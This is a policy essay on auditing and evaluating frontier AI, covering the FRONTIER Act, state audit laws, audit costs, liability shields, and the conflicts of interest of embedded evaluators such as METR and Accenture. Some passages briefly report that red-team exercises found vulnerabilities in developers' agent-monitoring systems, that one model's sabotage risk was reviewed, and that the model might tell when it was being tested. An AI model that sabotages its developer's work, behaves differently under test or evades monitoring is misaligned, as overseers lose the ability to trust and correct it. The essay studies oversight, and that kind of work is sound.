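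A very large developer must also retain a licensed IVO, which has the harder job of assessing whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that leaves a great deal to judgement. If an IVO values a model's benefits at $100 billion and the possible catastrophe at $5 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are worth $200 billion, the acceptable chance rises to 4 percent. The developer will usually know more than anyone else about both the benefits and the risk, so the IVO could be as vulnerable to capture through information as an agency would be.

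The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the states'. A new under secretary of commerce would license IVOs and write regulations requiring them to report their funding and revenue, and to check the independence of their own staff and leaders. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary would have to revoke its licence if it lost that independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give an IVO a reason to be strict, though the risk of losing its licence may be small if failures are rare or hard to detect.

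An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. If an IVO found the safeguards inadequate but the danger not imminent, the regulations might require corrective action, though the secretary could not use this power to stop the model. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill and asked for changes that would close this gap and let the government push companies to fix problems earlier.

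The sponsors' June draft required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill reserves licensed verification for the richest companies and lets smaller ones use an ordinary yearly audit. If the large developers wanted the bill to hold back the companies just behind them, this change worked against that aim.

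The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Preemption is a common method of corrosive capture, but here the federal replacement looks stronger on paper than the state laws. By the fourth day, a fine of $1 million a day would total more than the most Illinois can charge for a repeat violation. The risk lies in enforcement, because if the new office turned out to be weak or friendly to the industry, states could no longer make up for it with their own audit laws.

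The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and referral to committees in early September. On 17 September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a package eligible for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

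### The price of an audit

The compulsory audits have not started, so any estimate of their price is a guess. California's Government Operations Agency expected a 2025 version of AB 1405 to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is the cost of running the scheme for auditors, not the price of an audit. But auditors will pay annual registration fees, and if 20 of them had to split $5 million equally, each would owe $250,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might deter a small group of AI researchers from becoming auditors.

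Suppose the audit itself takes ten specialists a year and each costs $400,000, for a total of $4 million. The smallest company that Illinois covers would spend 0.8 percent of its revenue on the audit, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer just reaching the large tier would be spending an average of $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add 1.2 percent to that spending. At the bottom of the very large tier, the audit would add 0.12 percent, though ongoing assessment by an IVO would cost extra.

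These percentages fall as companies grow, as critics of fixed costs would expect, but none is large enough to decide whether a frontier developer can compete. The start-up with $50 million in annual revenue and a $167 million training run would not need an audit, because its revenue is far below the Illinois threshold and it would have to spend $1 billion within three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's large tier. If legislators removed the exemptions, the same $4 million would equal 8 percent of its revenue.

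The exemptions also protect some well-funded entrants. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but requires audits only of developers that also meet its revenue test. A company like Safe Superintelligence would therefore avoid the audit for as long as it sold nothing, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Too few auditors

Developers that can afford an audit may still struggle to find an auditor. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups told legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The groups were opposing AB 1405 and had a reason to overstate the problem, but supporters of auditing also admit that it exists. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts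 Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

A shortage of auditors would favour incumbents because they will hire first. By 2028 the leading developers will probably have contracts with the best auditors, who will know their systems. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies, and it may find every auditor busy or have to outbid richer rivals. Independence rules shrink the pool further, since many of the people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them.

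But none of these laws makes a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model, so a late auditor can't delay a launch as a late licence could. In Illinois, an entrant without an auditor would risk a fine of up to $1 million. The federal bill is more dangerous for entrants because, at $1 million a day, a 90-day search for an auditor could in theory cost $90 million, or 9 percent of the spending that puts a developer in the large tier. An enforcer would probably be lenient with a company that had tried to find an auditor, but the bill could instead suspend the fine when no qualified auditor is available.

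IVOs could have too few customers among the largest developers. Suppose that six developers qualify as very large and three IVOs share them equally. An IVO that lost one client would lose half its income, and every developer would know this. If 30 developers had to hire the same three IVOs, losing one client would cost an IVO a tenth of its income. The high threshold spares smaller companies the expense, but it makes IVOs more dependent on the largest ones. Several evaluators already have to manage this problem, since they have worked with the leading developers for years. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on the market and on whether IVOs remain independent.

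### Whose practice becomes the standard

Auditors need something to compare a company with, and the leading developers' practices are the obvious choice. SB 315 directs auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, though few exist for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act directs developers to draw on widely accepted industry approaches. Ball expects the leaders' practices to become a benchmark for everyone else, which he sees as an advantage. But a newcomer whose safety methods are different and just as good might have to copy an incumbent's committees and paperwork because auditors know how to check them.

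Late in the process, California changed who would write the criteria. The June 2026 version of SB 813 gave the task to a seven-member commission, with one seat for a larger AI business and one for a smaller business. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law gives the task to the Government Operations Agency, whose working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult outsiders, including start-ups, "as appropriate". A large developer can spare an engineer for months of meetings far more easily than a start-up can, so Wagner's account of influence through persistence may apply here.

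The federal bill has a partial remedy. An IVO proposes its own methods when it applies, and the government judges whether they are adequate instead of prescribing a single test. A developer with an unusual approach could look for an IVO that understands it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball has also held a post, praises this flexibility and calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. The remedy works only if several IVOs exist and the under secretary can tell an original method from a lax one.

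### Audits as a shield from liability

Protection from lawsuits is the most valuable thing a developer could get from an audit, and the original SB 813 might have provided it. The 2025 version had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms to certify models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes certification as creating a legal presumption that might protect the developer in a civil suit. This closely resembles Ball's exchange of oversight for immunity.

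The final law does not include the protection. It instead contains a clause, which the Assembly committee proposed in July 2026, that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system. A developer can show a court that it passed an audit, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the danger.

The case against a full shield is that liability grows with the harm a model can do, while an audit fee does not. Let p be the yearly chance of a harm for which the developer would have to pay, H the damages, and F the audit fee. Ignoring the cost of meeting the auditor's standard, the shield is worth

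p × H − F

If p is 0.1 percent and H is $10 billion, the developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. After a $4 million fee, the shield saves it $6 million a year. If its next model could do $100 billion of damage, the expected damages rise to $100 million and the shield saves $96 million. The victims bear the damages instead, and the developer has little financial reason to be safer than the audit requires.

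A liability shield would also favour incumbents, even if certification were voluntary. A company with a hundred times as many users as its rival probably faces far more claims over misuse but might pay a similar fee, so it would gain much more from certification. A start-up that could not afford certification would keep its full liability and might lose cautious customers.

Ball's proposal is narrower than this example. It covers tort claims over misuse by customers, leaves other laws in place and requires a higher standard of care in return. A strict audit might also do more than the threat of a lawsuit to prevent the worst disasters, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

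Removing the shield gave developers less reason to join SB 813's voluntary scheme. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have evidence to show a court. The criteria must, as far as practicable, allow audits that companies commission to satisfy similar laws, so a developer that has to pay for an audit in Illinois may be able to use it in California too. A smaller company with no such duty would pay the full price of an audit for a modest advantage in court.

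## Who pays the evaluators: METR, Accenture and embedded staff

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators voluntarily, long before the first compulsory audit. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access.

Most outside testers see little more than the model itself. Embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, find its blind spots and report incidents. It also admits that there are no set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, each developer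 decides these things and chooses its own evaluators.

### From promise to practice

In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

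Six METR employees now have office space and hardware at Anthropic, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing the withheld text.

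Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is at an early stage and has more limited access and publication rights than METR.

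OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had just fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals matter to embedded evaluation either way, because evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to. Private interviews with staff, which METR had asked developers to allow, would help.

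Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts this with big banks, which get whole teams and rotating staff. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by an invitation that Anthropic could withdraw.

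### METR's donors and staff

David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it adds on its *Featured Research* page that it "does not accept compensation" for risk assessments. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*.

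METR now refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to such gifts if they came from people below senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In its statement on conflicts of interest, METR commits to reducing them where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments.

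Developers do give METR free use of their models. METR calls the amount significant but does not put a price on it. It uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew access would disrupt much more than METR's assessment of that developer.

The best-known version of the charge about investors comes from Kevin Bass, a Substack author whose post on X drew nearly five million views. He claims that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two grant-makers, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim and says it has not been checked. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Moskovitz has said he does not personally benefit from the shares.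 Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's published donor list includes neither grant-maker, but METR does not say the list is complete, and it includes pooled funds, which combine money from many people.

Two names that do appear on the list are better evidence for the critics. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had taken part. Tallinn has been the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences.

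| Alleged tie | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI companies pay METR | METR denies it, and its critics have produced no evidence of payment |
| AI companies give METR free use of their models | Documented by METR |
| METR employs people who used to work for developers | Documented; El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
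| People who invested in Anthropic fund METR | Documented for Tallinn and Schmidt, through the bodies they fund; this does not show what they still own |
| Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund METR | The stake is documented, the flow of money to METR is not |
| Donors or former employers influence METR's findings | No public evidence |

Sacks is therefore right that the ties exist. How much they matter depends on what the donors want and what they can do to METR. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a favourable review, but METR has many donors and would lose only part of its income if an angry one left. Employment ties are harder to avoid while qualified assessors are so scarce, and former employees may share their old colleagues' assumptions even if they have no obligation to them.

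### What METR has published about the companies

In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed one way AI research could speed up substantially.

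Two other projects tested developers' defences. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also revealed new vulnerabilities.

METR has been less critical on whether the risk is acceptable. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was low, according to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Its main worry was that the model could tell when it was being tested, which would make the tests less informative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter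 on AI, reports that in October METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of that August report. It calls both of them external reviews. As of late November, its list of updates included nothing labelled as the work of the six people inside Anthropic.

This record does not suggest that donors have bought METR's silence. Anthropic did not retaliate either, and five months after the critical May review it gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But the record covers only what developers let METR see. METR lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 19 were partnerships with the companies concerned. The three without company involvement all dealt with Chinese models. An evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to be tactful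 even if they don't pay it.

Readers also have to take some of the evidence on trust. Anthropic's February report relied substantially on unpublished internal material, and METR did not review whether the company was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reports that in an earlier study of four developers, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

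In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". It was right to say so, because a company that invites a few researchers to comment on its own report has not been through anything like a financial audit, even if its press releases suggest otherwise.

### Accenture and the billion dollars

Anthropic wrote that it and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest "at least $1 billion" over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture described the same sum more loosely, as investment in AI safety. The figure could include salaries, software and computing that each company buys for itself. Neither company has announced a $1 billion contract between them, although press reports in September gave the impression that Anthropic had hired Accenture for that amount. Anthropic has confirmed that it will fund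 Accenture's evaluation work directly, but has not said how much it will pay.

Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic's funding. Even if Anthropic paid the full $1 billion, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. Its commercial partnership with Anthropic is more of a problem. Since 2025 the two companies have worked together to build Anthropic's Claude models into the work of Accenture's clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its consultants would have to explain this to the clients they had sold it to.

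Accenture and METR therefore have different conflicts of interest. Accenture would risk fees and sales by publishing an unwelcome report, while METR would risk its access, its free use of models and perhaps the goodwill of some donors. The people doing the work at Accenture may feel more pressure than the company's size suggests, because Faculty joined only in March 2026 and a large contract with a famous client could matter a great deal to its managers. But Faculty also tests systems for governments and other AI developers, and it could lose that work if it gained a reputation for leniency.

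On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wanted evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. They did not object to payment itself. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its work with Claude is too small to count as significant. METR seems to meet all three, because the letter did not mention donors or free access.

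Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price because it believes that evaluation will not become a functioning industry otherwise. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but a client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

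Anthropic accepts that its arrangement is not ideal. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run and plans to use evaluators with different funding sources until then, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

### Evidence from factories and bonds

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest with the old one.

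Under the new system the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent did. Many reported readings fell just under the limit. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the incentives mattered and not just the choice of auditor. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut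 back.

The experiment tested a package of changes, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment or repeat measurement would achieve without the other. Its audits were also easier to check than AI evaluations, because anyone with the right equipment can measure the dust in a chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. With AI, two honest evaluators can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

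Credit ratings resemble AI evaluation more closely because they also involve judgement about rare events. The large agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s bond issuers have paid for them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a package of mortgages to whichever agency would rate it highest. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

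Bad models and a nationwide fall in house prices also contributed to that failure, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. The early 1970s provide a better test, because Moody's already charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it began to charge issuers too. Its ratings then rose to about the same level.

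### Arrangements that would answer the charge

Let V be the value of the business that an evaluator expects from a developer in future, and d the chance that an unfavourable report loses it. Let r be the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L what the evaluator would then lose. Honesty pays when

r × L > d × V

Suppose an evaluator expects $100 million in future fees from a client, and an unfavourable report has a 30 percent chance of ending the relationship. Reporting honestly then costs the evaluator $30 million on average. If a lenient report has only a 5 percent chance of being exposed, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the evaluator more than $600 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 percent lowers that threshold to $60 million. For METR, the value at risk would be access rather than fees, but the reasoning is the same.

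**Assignment by lot** lowers d, because a developer cannot replace an evaluator it dislikes. The draw would have to exclude evaluators with other business at the developer, or Accenture might still end up assessing the company whose models it helps to sell. Random assignment also needs more qualified evaluators than exist today. A new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems, so a term of two or three years would make more sense than a new draw for each model. In 2010 Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for credit ratings, in which a board would assign agencies to complex securities, but the commission never adopted one.

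**Pooled fees** keep an evaluator's income from depending on one developer's satisfaction. If five developers each paid $40 million a year into a fund, it could spend $200 million a year on evaluators without any of the five choosing who received it. The fund's board would have to be independent of the developers. Pooling also does little good if a company can choose its supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another regulator. Accenture would also still earn income from Claude even if a fund replaced Anthropic's payments to it.

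**Re-checks** raise r and counter bias from any source, including friendship and shared assumptions. A second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the first one's work with the same access. The first evaluator should face a penalty for overlooking or leaving out evidence, but not merely for reaching a different conclusion, because honest experts can disagree.

How the government uses the results also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to model a market of private AI regulators, where companies and regulators copy the most successful strategies. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave safely while regulators are alert. The regulators then catch nobody, earn nothing and stop investing in better methods, and the companies can become reckless again. The paper recommends paying regulators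 by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found. This is only a model, and the recommendation depends on the government being able to discover what regulators missed, which is the purpose of the re-checks.

**Cooling-off periods** can stop evaluators from assessing a recent employer and from going to work for a company they have just assessed. In AB 1405, California's legislators weakened a rule against taking such jobs. For now, a short ban combined with a requirement that evaluators sell any shares in the companies they assess may be more practical than a long ban.

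When evaluators have the right to publish their findings, outsiders can judge whether they have been lenient. METR has this right at Anthropic, but SecureBio needs permission, so Anthropic could suppress an unwelcome finding about biological weapons. An evaluator paid by the developer needs the right even more than METR does, and Accenture does not yet have it on the same terms. A government body could settle disputes over redactions, because METR can now complain publicly that Anthropic has removed too much but cannot show anyone what was removed.

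None of these measures would remove investors from METR's list of donors. METR could deal with that itself by publishing how much each large donor gives and which of them own shares in the companies it assesses.

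## Mandatory testing before release: the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI proposals of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all proposed that outsiders examine the most capable models. Some of their plans would also let someone block the release of a dangerous model, which no embedded evaluator can do.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic now wanted more than the disclosure laws it had supported. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thought a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had ended that doubt. Anthropic's summary under the same title reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

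This was a change of position for Anthropic, which had objected to SB 1047 in 2024 partly because the attorney general could have gone to court before any harm occurred. New evidence of danger is a good reason for such a change, but Anthropic also had a much larger business to protect by 2026, when its revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion.

### Who tests, who pays and who can refuse

The Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic 2026), would have developers test their own models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would then examine the models and the developer's unredacted risk report, and publish a review. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic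 also suggests public or pooled funding. The Gujarat experiment supports both ideas, but Anthropic lists random assignment as an option rather than a requirement.

OpenAI released its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on 3 June. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, examine the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reproduces the plan with comments for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

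Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on its board and expected most of the money to come from industry. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

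Altman also proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards, assess models and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He raised the idea with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and set it out in the *Financial Times* on 1 July.

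| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISI, plus private auditors every year | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | The forum would analyse capabilities and risks |
| Who writes the test | The developer; government sets standards for evaluators | CAISI, together with developers and others | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The forum sets standards |
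| Who pays | Undecided; public or pooled money suggested | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire the auditors | Mostly the industry | Not stated |
| Who has to comply | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also pass a test of revenue or spending | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Countries and companies that join |
| Who can block a release | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Nobody | The body, once passing becomes compulsory | Not stated; the forum could withhold access |
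| Appeal | Fast-track review by a court | None described | None described | Not stated |

Only Hassabis's compulsory stage is clearly licensing, because a developer would have to pass testing before releasing a model. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that had completed the required steps could release a model unless the government blocked it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei as wanting an agency with power to block models "from Day 1", but under Anthropic's text, legislators could start with a less strict approach.

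Altman's forum is the hardest to judge. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and reports violations but relies on governments to punish them. Inspectors can visit a uranium plant, but SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. The forum's main sanction would apparently be to withhold the models its members sell, so a country that wanted to build a rival model might have to give up either its plans or its access to American AI.

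OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules that would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and would not entrench incumbents. He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" California's SB 53, although the company had lobbied against the bill and accepted it only after it passed. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the newer California bills, and said that recent advances had changed its view.

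### From framework to draft bill

In October Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report on the contents. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, but only if a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The catastrophe would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

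This is weaker than the June framework, which would have let an agency act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and also when a developer skipped a required evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator. The numbers in the draft match California's, but the word "imminent" could make a large difference. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus, and that the laboratory work would take a year. A judge might well decide that the danger was serious but not imminent, and the developer could keep selling the model.

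Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) says that under the bill, the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. That is too strong. The government could not stop the model's release, but Anthropic says its draft preserves state common law on liability, so victims could still sue. The magazine also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

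Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and promised to revise its preemption clause so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework, and the October draft does not seem to meet that condition. Mowshowitz thought such a weak opening bid showed how little Anthropic would settle for. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

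OpenAI did the same in 2022 and 2023, when it sought lighter regulation in Brussels than Altman's testimony in Washington would suggest. A high bar for blocking models protects competitors too, so it does not keep them out. If the draft is an attempt at capture, it is corrosive capture, which weakens regulation. Anthropic may also have judged that Congress would not pass anything stronger, which would explain a modest first draft equally well.

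### What aircraft certification involves

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published standards. The FAA also approves the manufacturer's production system and certifies each aircraft as airworthy. Many of the standards are numerical. For example, engineers must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft can be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No evaluator can give a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will help somebody build a weapon.

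The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, shows the danger of this arrangement. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and made it more powerful during development. The FAA staff who set pilot training requirements did not learn about the change in time. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it.

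Anthropic's framework avoids the worst part of this arrangement by barring evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. But evaluators would still start from the developer's own tests and risk report, and would have to trust the developer to reveal what it knew. Late changes would also be a problem. Anthropic would require a new published assessment when a developer releases a materially more capable model or weakens its safeguards, but the developer would be the first to judge whether a change was large enough to count.

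Aviation also moves much more slowly than AI. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, even though it was a new version of an old aircraft, while AI developers release models every few months. Aviation also doesn't provide much evidence about whether certification keeps new companies out. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, but designing one would cost billions of dollars even if no certificate were required.

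### What the brokers' regulator has done

Hassabis modeled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, according to SiliconANGLE. In 2024 FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its members, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critique of Hassabis's plan. Fines brought in another $66 million, so members paid about $14.50 in regulatory fees for every dollar in fines.

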